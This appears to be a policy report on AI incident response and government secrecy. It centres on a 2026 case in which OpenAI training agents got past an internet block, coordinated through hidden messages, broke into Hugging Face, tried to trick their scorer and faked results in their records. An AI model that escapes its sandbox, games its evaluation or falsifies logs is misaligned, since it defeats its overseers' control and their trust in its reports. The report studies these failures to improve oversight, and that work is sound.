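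Confirming an incident can take days. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May said ordinary network monitoring may not reveal that an agent's behaviour has changed or that it is following instructions hidden in a document. Responders need to know whether an outsider hijacked the agent to decide whether to look for an attacker or for a fault in the training. Early accounts are also often wrong. In the week after the Hugging Face attack became public, an anonymous source said that three OpenAI models had taken part, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, but OpenAI later counted two.

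To contain an agent, responders may have to cancel its permissions everywhere as well as disconnect a computer, because the agent may hold passwords for several services. The Vanguard USA reports that the voluntary federal guidance published in October advises developers to have shutdown policies for monitoring failures as well as unauthorized actions. This is good advice because a developer whose monitors have failed cannot know what its agents are doing. But no agency has clear power to order a company to shut down a model it runs only internally, so a council would have to persuade the company to do so.

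Containment can destroy evidence, because wiping a computer removes both the intruder and the traces it left. The federal guidance recommends keeping the model's weights and the environment it was working in, to the extent that investigators need them. This is more important for AI than for ordinary software, because a model may respond differently if put in the same situation again, so investigators cannot count on reproducing the incident.

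An investigation has to establish whether anyone committed a crime and why the model acted as it did. The FBI is equipped to investigate the possible crime, but American computer crime law generally requires that a person acted intentionally, and it may be that nobody did if the AI agents acted on their own. CAISI has the expertise to study the model's behaviour, but it can do so only if the developer agrees.

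Before restarting agents, a developer should check that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work, and its senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. The guidance does not require any agency's approval. Victims at this stage risk repairing too much too quickly. In late 2026, patches for flaws that AI had found caused a series of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A council could help agencies and software companies agree on which repairs are urgent and which need more testing.

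When an incident is reviewed, the developer usually decides what outsiders may examine. The Decoder reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argued soon after the July attack that companies should log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least check the company's findings.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of how companies and agencies coordinate. Most of the chronology comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

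The first signs appeared in May. During training, OpenAI had given some agents tasks that they could not complete without internet access, which it had blocked. The agents looked for ways around the block and began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the unauthorized access.

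| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to discover that agents have taken control of the internal software service. They shut it down and preserve its data. | OpenAI's responders |
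| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw that the agents used. | OpenAI and JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw. | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them. | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has reported it to law enforcement. | The public, but not who was responsible |
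| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. | Neither company knows of the connection |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity linked to a hacking test. | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection. | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible. | The public |

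Hugging Face noticed the attack with AI tools that sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender studying an attack from a person planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from China, which it ran on its own computers.

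The damage was limited. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing what each had found. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in on its own systems. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI network address during its investigation.

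OpenAI started to contain the agents in the first hours of 20 July. It removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled the places where they exchanged messages, and stopped the test. But the model was harder to stop. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its model family. Two days later, the company ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, nine days after it found the connection, it discovered and shut down another version from the same family, the last that it has reported.

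Public agencies seem to have played a small part. Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not notice the attack until after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). This fits the dates, since Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Standard that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs' *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). An agency may have helped privately, but in OpenAI's account the companies found the connection by talking to each other.

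Warnings to other victims took longer. OpenAI reviewed its models' wider activity on the internet and by 25 September had notified dozens of organizations, including governments and universities, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Press reports said that the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were affected, so the government that might have coordinated the response was also a victim. OpenAI said it first saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and only later understood that the models had used unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. An agency that accepted the first description might have sent only network specialists.

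### What the August reports found

OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of causes. The test contained impossible tasks, the models kept trying for a long time, and messages from some agents drew others away from their own tasks. OpenAI also reported that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is some reassurance for ChatGPT's users, but it is little evidence of how models will behave in the next internal test, because developers remove safeguards when they want to measure what a model can do.

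OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In early July, the managers responsible for detecting incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarized the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of what agents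 had done, including their written reasoning. The agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Fewer were looking for the answers to particular tasks.

The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. More than 7% of the records contained fake results, although these were easy to spot. The investigators saw no case in which an agent changed the original records, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, investigators of future incidents should not rely on logs that the agents could access.

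METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. They did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how OpenAI handled it, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The public account of the missed alerts therefore comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company engaged by OpenAI, helped validate key findings.

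### What a council could have sped up

A council could probably have saved a few days between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face had told the police and the public that an AI agent had attacked it, and a council with a contact at each frontier developer could have asked all of them that day whether their agents had connected to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had found the answer on 17 July, it would have gained three days.

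Those days would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack had ended on 13 July, but they might have protected OpenAI. On 19 July agents took control of some of OpenAI's research computers and opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. An earlier question might not have prevented this, since OpenAI's staff learned where to look only from the alert on 19 July and might have searched the logs before then and found nothing.

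A council could also have helped Hugging Face analyse the attack. It could keep a list of vetted security teams and arrange for developers to relax their models' safeguards for those teams in an emergency. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien recommend giving federal agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to the best models for cyber defence. A platform like Hugging Face might not belong to any of these groups, so the council's list would need to include other organisations too.

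The same memo proposes a common format for alerts about attacks by AI agents, and an exchange where large AI and cloud companies would work together to detect these attacks. If both companies had used such a format in July, software might have matched the network address and the stolen credentials without waiting for a phone call. Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, already have a private channel, having agreed in March 2025 to share information on threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face was not one of the six, and future victims will often be outside the group too.

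No council could have corrected OpenAI's decisions to let one test continue on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July, because nobody outside the company knew about them and OpenAI had no federal duty to report such events. Even if it had reported the June alert, officials would have needed enough expertise to see that the alert was more serious than the many harmless ones a large company gets. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond. Its members have an interest in this argument because they would have to do the reporting, but the June alert supports it.

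A council also could not have kept up with the attack. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. Even officials who had known from the start might not have held their first call by then. Against an attack this fast, the government can do most of its useful work in advance, by helping developers build better test environments and agreeing who will stop a model when an alarm sounds.

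### Exercises and playbooks

A playbook sets out who does what in an incident, and an exercise tests whether it works. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked playbooks and frameworks for incident response third for cost-effectiveness among all their priorities. NIST has said it plans a community of specialists on AI incidents, which could hold tabletop exercises where participants talk through an invented incident. The October guidance also recommends drills.

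The July attack would make a good scenario. The organizers could give each team only what its real counterpart knew. The developer's team would get an alert about a test that often produces false alarms, and the victim's team would see an intrusion by an unknown agent. The FBI's team would receive the victim's report, and CISA's team would hear from a second company with similar traces in its network. One network address would link the four teams' information. Observers would record how long the teams took to find the connection, whether anyone had authority to stop the model, and whether somebody wiped a server that investigators needed.

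In a second round, the organizers could make the escaped agent look like a foreign state's hacking operation. The FBI and the intelligence agencies might then classify their information, and the developer's engineers would stop receiving the clues they needed. The round would test whether the agencies can write a tear-line in an hour instead of a week.

People at exercises of this kind expect an emergency, so they will take the first alert seriously. This makes the exercises a poor test of OpenAI's hardest decision in June, which was whether an alert mattered at all. Unannounced tests, like the quarterly attacks Nevo recommends, would show more about how staff make that decision on an ordinary day.

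A playbook also becomes outdated when officials leave. Sean Cairncross, who had worked closely with Clayton, lost his job as National Cyber Director shortly after the November elections. Kirsten Davies, previously the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him. Around the same time, senators were questioning the president's nominee to lead CISA over proposed cuts to its budget and staff. If a plan depends on these officials knowing one another, agencies will need to rehearse it again.

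### How the Justice Department avoids clashes

Several prosecutors may investigate the same AI incident without knowing about each other. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is responsible for preventing this. The attorney general's two representatives chair it, and its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department, according to the National Law Review.

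To coordinate cases, the task force can require the department's offices to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they seek charges or agree to a settlement. Suppose prosecutors in San Francisco suspect an engineer of stealing trade secrets, while the National Security Division suspects the same engineer of working for a foreign government. If the prosecutors arrested the engineer, the foreign contacts would disappear. If both offices had notified the task force, it could ask San Francisco to wait or combine the cases.

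The rule does not seem to require the task force's approval. But according to an article in the National Law Review, notification could still slow investigations and will probably give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. The rule also works only if the task force asks the right offices, since they do not have to report every case automatically.

The task force has no authority over investigators outside the department. The FTC, state attorneys general and Congress can all demand information from the same developer. Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Each request is reasonable, but together they can take up the time of the few engineers who understand the incident. Ferguson's committee in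 the Super Intelligence Force could get federal agencies to share one set of answers, but it could not speak for Congress or the states.

Repairs can also conflict with prosecution, because prosecutors may want a company to leave a server untouched while CISA is advising it to rebuild the server that night. The task force coordinates cases and was not set up to settle such technical disputes. The FBI takes part in both the investigation and the wider response, so it may be best placed to copy the evidence quickly and let the repairs go ahead.

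### Incidents that cross borders

An AI agent running in California can break into a computer in another country within seconds, and the victim's government may have no quick way to find out whose agent it was. Australia learned about the intrusion into its Medicare portal when OpenAI reported it, nearly three months late.

The danger in an AI incident involving the United States and China is that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use such a channel to say that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Beijing would have good reason to doubt this, because a state that had ordered an attack would say the same. To convince Beijing, American officials might have to reveal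 which model was responsible, how it had escaped and what they knew about the Chinese network. The company would regard some of this as a trade secret, and the government might classify the rest. The two countries could agree in advance on a short list of facts that each would disclose, such as the time of the incident, the network addresses involved and whether the agent was still active.

Allies have less reason to distrust one another, but secrecy rules can still stop them from sharing incident reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that the European AI Office will receive incident reports that could be useful to American security agencies. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Without such an agreement, American agencies might not see a report about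 an American company. Within the United States, some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, so an agency in Illinois could hold a worrying report that it has no means of acting on.

National AI institutes are natural partners because their staff understand the technology. Rosen and Covino want CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute to share more information, test frontier models together and exchange staff. In an incident, the British institute could quickly check whether a model had shown the same behaviour in its tests. It would probably need the developer's consent to share some results. CAISI could not send it anything from the NSA's classified benchmark without the proper approval. Both institutes would also need direct contact with someone who can order others to act.

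For urgent warnings, agencies could send foreign partners a tear-line that describes the signs of the attack but leaves out the developer's name, the model and the source. A hospital in Australia can remove an AI agent from its network without knowing which company developed it.

The United Nations Security Council can discuss AI and its effects on international security, but it has no operational role in an AI incident. It could not trace an agent, warn a victim or get a developer to shut down a model. Governments would have to do this directly with one another and the company concerned.

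## Secrecy and public accountability

Officials can warn a foreign hospital quickly if they leave out the source and the developer's name, but those omissions later make it hard for anyone outside government to judge whether officials handled the incident well. A security council for AI would have this problem in most of its work, because it would deal with intelligence reports, unrepaired flaws and companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

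### What secrecy protects

Secrecy is easiest to justify when it protects intelligence sources. If a foreign service discovers that one of its officers told the NSA about a planned theft, it can arrest the officer, and the NSA loses any further warnings from that person. But this reason justifies withholding only the details that could identify the source, which may be a few lines of a long report and rarely include the conclusion that a model is in danger.

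Unrepaired flaws need to be kept secret for a shorter time, because once most users have installed a patch, secrecy mainly protects the reputation of whoever made the mistake. Some technical details stay dangerous for longer. For example, if a trick gets an open model to help with a biological weapon, nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

Companies also report more candidly when competitors and plaintiffs can't read what they write. American law already reflects this argument, for example in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which exempts some voluntarily submitted security information from freedom-of-information requests. The argument supports withholding names and commercial details in reports of near misses, but not aggregate figures. It is weaker when an incident has harmed outsiders, because they need to know what happened to them.

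The White House has claimed more secrecy than these arguments justify. A spokesperson defended keeping the framework for testing new models private by saying that even if materials are unclassified, officials are not "going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Officials need privacy to argue over drafts, but the framework is a finished set of rules that companies are already using.

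### What secrecy can hide

In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. About 50 years later, the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy. It described poor maintenance and missing heat shields, and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. A security council could hide similar errors, perhaps without meaning to. If the NSA's secret benchmark contained a faulty task, for instance, hardly anyone would be able to notice.

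Secrecy can also hide favours. After export controls took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June, the Commerce Department let organizations on an unpublished list use one of the models, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026). El-Mallawany is a lawyer for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing the government for records. The organizations may all have had urgent security work, but outsiders cannot check. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the decision to block the models as the outcome of a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders close to Trump. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, with little effect on the decision.

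Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* argues that this administration has used regulation to set companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies before. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, but the worry about favouritism extends beyond Trump's opponents. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups (2026) asked Trump to publish the rules. The signatories include the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They warned that rules known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, though they accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions.

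Officials also tend to classify too much. Executive Order 13526 forbids them to classify information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment, but they are seldom punished for classifying too much and may lose their jobs for releasing a real secret. Erwin Griswold, who as solicitor general had asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, estimated that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified.

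The public cannot check what officials and companies claim about secret tests. OpenAI's chief executive called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", but CBS News noted that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review or say whether it took place.

Most good arguments for secrecy concern the facts of a particular case, such as who told the NSA or where a network is vulnerable, while most good arguments against it concern the system's rules, legal basis, participants and error rate. A government can therefore publish a lot without revealing what it most needs to protect. The difficult cases are those in which the same fact would reveal both a source and an official's mistake.

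### The nuclear precedent

Ordinary information is open until an official classifies it, and officials can normally classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for nuclear weapons. Under that act and its 1954 replacement, information about how to design, make or use such a weapon is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides to release it. The rule, often called "born secret", is still in force. On its face, it applies even to a private citizen who works out such information alone.

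In 1979 the US government tried to enforce the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to secret documents. When the magazine refused to cut the technical parts of his article, the Justice Department went to court, and in March Judge Robert Warren banned publication. Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war, whereas wrongly ruling against it would restrict the press. The magazine's lawyers could read the government's secret evidence but not discuss it with their clients.

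The ban lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher helping the defence found a detailed weapons report that officials had mistakenly made available on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In September a local newspaper printed a letter from an amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

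A born-secret rule for AI would cover the work of thousands of engineers at private companies before anyone had judged whether it was dangerous. It would also silence American researchers while their competitors in China continued to publish. The case for secrecy is stronger for model weights than for ideas about training, because developers can secure a file of weights, but neither they nor the government can do much to stop other people from having the same idea. In one way, the case is also stronger for weights than it was for Morland's article. His readers still needed plutonium and a factory, while someone with stolen weights needs only enough computers to run them.

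### CAISI's silence and the classified annex

In June 2026, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. It adds that CAISI kept testing models internally, and that the White House had also made CAISI remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

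The order's main deadlines passed on 1 August, but in November CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). CAISI did contribute to the October guidance on AI incidents, but outsiders most need findings about named models, such as its 2025 comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Other researchers could examine and dispute that comparison because it was published.

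Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. CAISI was already in a weak position. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's.

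Some people think a closer connection could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money, and Transformer's account of the June decision suggests that it had too little of both. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Either side could be right, but the informality is hard to defend. If an official asks for a change to a test report over the phone, an investigator may never find out who asked or why.

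The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. It pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and the study of AI risks Trump had commissioned. In June its spokeswoman had said the whole administration was working closely together. Neither statement explains why a halt linked to the order outlasted the order's deadlines. Cairncross, who has since lost his job, had clashed with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). His successor could allow publication again.

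Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that Trump's choice of Clayton and Michael shows the administration presenting model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, which he thinks overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Security officials can care about those subjects too, but they have less reason to publish about them.

NSPM-11's classified annex is a separate problem. It was due on 3 September, and the White House said only that it would "address sensitive national security issues". Such annexes are common. President Biden's memorandum also had one, which covered subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI (White House, 2024).

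But Biden also published a framework to go with his memorandum. As EPIC points out, it banned certain uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 replaced this with nothing comparable. If any such limits exist now, they may be in the annex, where the people they protect cannot read them. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. This second objection is only partly fair, because the same sentence also requires agencies to respect constitutional protections, without limiting them to citizens.

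The government responds that the memorandum makes accountability central. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls civil liberties "non-negotiable" and describes a chain of command from the American people through the president to the soldier. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found the language close to Biden's but doubted that people would trust this White House to follow it. Nguyen thought Congress should write the limits into law. Under the memorandum, when an agency head exempts a company from the rule on ending contracts, the written notice goes to two presidential advisers and no one outside the White House.

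### Who can hold a secret body to account

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees in Congress | Secret briefings and documents about intelligence work | Testimony and documents, by subpoena |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret material from the intelligence agencies | The agencies' information, unless a minister refuses |
| Inspectors general | The records of their own agency | Those records, and documents from companies by subpoena |
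| Courts | The evidence in a case that somebody brings | Release of records, or an end to unlawful action |
| The public, under open-government laws | Records and meetings that no exemption covers | Release, through a court if necessary |
| Whistleblowers | What they have seen at work | Nothing, though they can prompt an inquiry |
| Independent incident reviewers | What the law or the company gives them | Anything from nothing to full access |

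**Legislative committees.** The Senate and House set up their intelligence committees in the 1970s after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The law now requires the president to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can also hold up funding and, in the Senate, appointments, but they depend on officials to answer them honestly. In March 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told a senator at a public hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The senator knew this was false but could not lawfully say so, and the public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks. In 2014 the CIA admitted that its staff had improperly searched computers used by Senate investigators.

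Oversight of an AI council would be split among congressional committees. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA and the DNI's office, but others oversee CAISI, CISA and the FTC. A law that created a council should name one committee with access to all of the council's work, and pay for cleared staff who understand AI.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and can keep passages out of their reports if publication would harm the agencies' work. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference. He did not clear it before the general election in December, and it was published in July 2020. The committee has complained that governments keep moving security work into departments it does not oversee. The AI Security Institute is part of one such department, the science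 and technology department, so the committee might need a wider remit to examine the institute's secret work.

**Inspectors general** are internal watchdogs who can read their agency's secret files without waiting for a lawsuit. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's secret applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The secret court that approved the applications had missed them. Inspectors general are easy to remove, though. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The Super Intelligence Force has no inspector general of its own, so each agency's watchdog can see only that agency's part of the work.

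Courts can reject a false claim of national security. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after delivering them for use in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found Anthropic had no such access and that officials wanted to punish the company for criticizing them. She also noted that, days before applying the label, the Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the technology it was calling dangerous.

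Anthropic knew what had happened to it and could afford to sue. A person who only suspects secret harm often can't get a court to hear the case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an NSA surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency was likely to collect their messages. A small developer left off a secret list of partners could have the same difficulty.

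Protect Democracy's lawsuit shows how slowly freedom-of-information laws can work. The group asked four agencies for the AI testing framework on 7 August 2026. According to El-Mallawany, three missed the ten-day legal deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request, and the group sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

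The government found 30 records on the AI framework, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions, including one for classified information, but in August a White House official reportedly treated the framework as unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified some of it later, which the rules allow in limited circumstances even after someone has requested a document. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the government may withhold them.

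A council modelled on the National Security Council might escape the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) completely, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the NSC is not an "agency" under that law. Agencies that are covered can still fail to provide the staff to handle requests. A watchdog group sued in 2025 after the Centers for Disease Control closed its FOIA office, and a judge has let part of the case continue, according to Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge allows lawsuit challenging FOIA office closure to move forward*.

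Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, committees that advise the government must normally announce their meetings and open them to the public. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, opened none of its plenary or working group meetings in its first year, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. EPIC sued, and a judge ruled that both the advisory committee act and the freedom-of-information law applied to the commission. The commission then began holding public meetings and still finished its work.

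The act doesn't cover committees made up entirely of federal officials. Whether it covers the Super Intelligence Force may therefore depend on whether Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks count as full members from outside government. The DNI, who chairs the Force, can also exempt committees of the DNI's office by deciding that national security requires it.

**Whistleblowers.** An American intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The director of national intelligence (DNI) or agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting DNI did not send it to Congress within seven days. Congress received it only after the dispute became public, and Trump fired the inspector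 general the following April. The law forbids retaliation, but an employee who loses a clearance must mostly rely on appeals inside the government.

Staff at AI companies are outside this system unless they work on an intelligence contract. California's SB 53 protects some of them if they report a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an agent escape might have to rely on weaker general laws. A council should be able to receive reports from any employee through a cleared person, so that the employee doesn't have to guess which facts are secret.

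### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board came closest to the kind of independent inquiry that AI incidents need. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022. Rosenzweig (2026) explains in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that it was modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its members were federal officials and private security experts, who could not impose fines or compel anyone to give evidence.

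The board's best-known report, from April 2024, examined a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organizations, including the email of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

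It also led Microsoft to correct its account of how the hackers obtained the key. The company had published a theory, then realized that it had no evidence for part of it. It left the theory uncorrected for months and changed it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. A company investigating itself would have had little reason to press for the correction. Microsoft's chief executive told staff soon afterwards to put security ahead of new features.

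The board had weaknesses. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds intrusions, but it reviewed a software flaw instead. It depended on companies' goodwill, and some members worked for technology companies that might compete with the one under review. Worst of all, the homeland security department could easily end it. The department dismissed the members in January 2025, before they had finished their inquiry into the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon, and they never published a report on it.

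Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, argued for such a body again in November 2026, during the wave of outages at companies and federal agencies. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem for its outage, and the transportation secretary blamed a router for the aviation regulator's. Both may have been right, but no independent board could check their explanations or look for a common cause. Senator Ed Markey had already proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies like OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

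A new board should copy more of the transportation board's design than the last one did. Congress established the transportation board and gave it subpoena power, and plaintiffs cannot use its reports on the causes of a crash as evidence in a claim for damages. This restriction helps witnesses speak freely, while the public can still read the findings.

### Four remedies

**Paired reports.** For each important decision, the council would write a secret report and a public one at the same time. This would force officials to work out which details are sensitive. But a public version can mislead by what it omits. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a public paper based on it. The public paper left out many of the caveats and dissenting views, which made the evidence look much stronger. A council should therefore have to include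 its level of confidence and any dissent in the public version. An inspector general who has read both reports should certify that the public one is not misleading.

Under the current rules, most classified documents become public automatically after 25 years. That is far too long for AI, where a report may be of only historical interest after three. A better starting point for publishing reports on AI incidents would be 90 days, which is how long security researchers often give a software company to repair a flaw before they publish it.

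Governments tend to extend such delays. A 1992 law told agencies to release their files on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, but presidents postponed releasing some of them for years. Delayed release also works only if someone keeps the records. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the law on preserving presidential records unconstitutional. In May a judge ordered White House staff to comply with it, according to Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*. A council would need its own legal duty to keep records, and it should need the consent of someone outside it to extend a delay.

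The council could publish how many AI incidents companies had reported and how many models the NSA had designated as covered frontier models. The DNI's office already publishes yearly surveillance statistics. For 2021, it reported up to 3.4 million FBI searches for Americans in one collection of foreign intelligence. That figure gave Congress and the public something specific to ask about without exposing any investigation.

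Counts of designations and incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many reviews and searches took place, so the council should publish those numbers too. Three designations out of four models reviewed would suggest a very different threshold from three out of 40, and a fall in reported incidents might mean that AI agents had become safer or that companies had stopped looking. But if the NSA reported one designation in a month when only one American developer released a model, everyone would know which model it was. Publishing six-month totals instead would reduce that risk.

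The council's powers would expire after, say, three years unless the legislature renewed them. The surveillance power behind those FBI searches also expires unless renewed, and Congress tightened the rules on the searches when it renewed the power in 2024. The published count of searches helped critics make their case. But legislatures also miss deadlines, as Congress did in 2025 when it let the legal protections for sharing information about cyber threats lapse.

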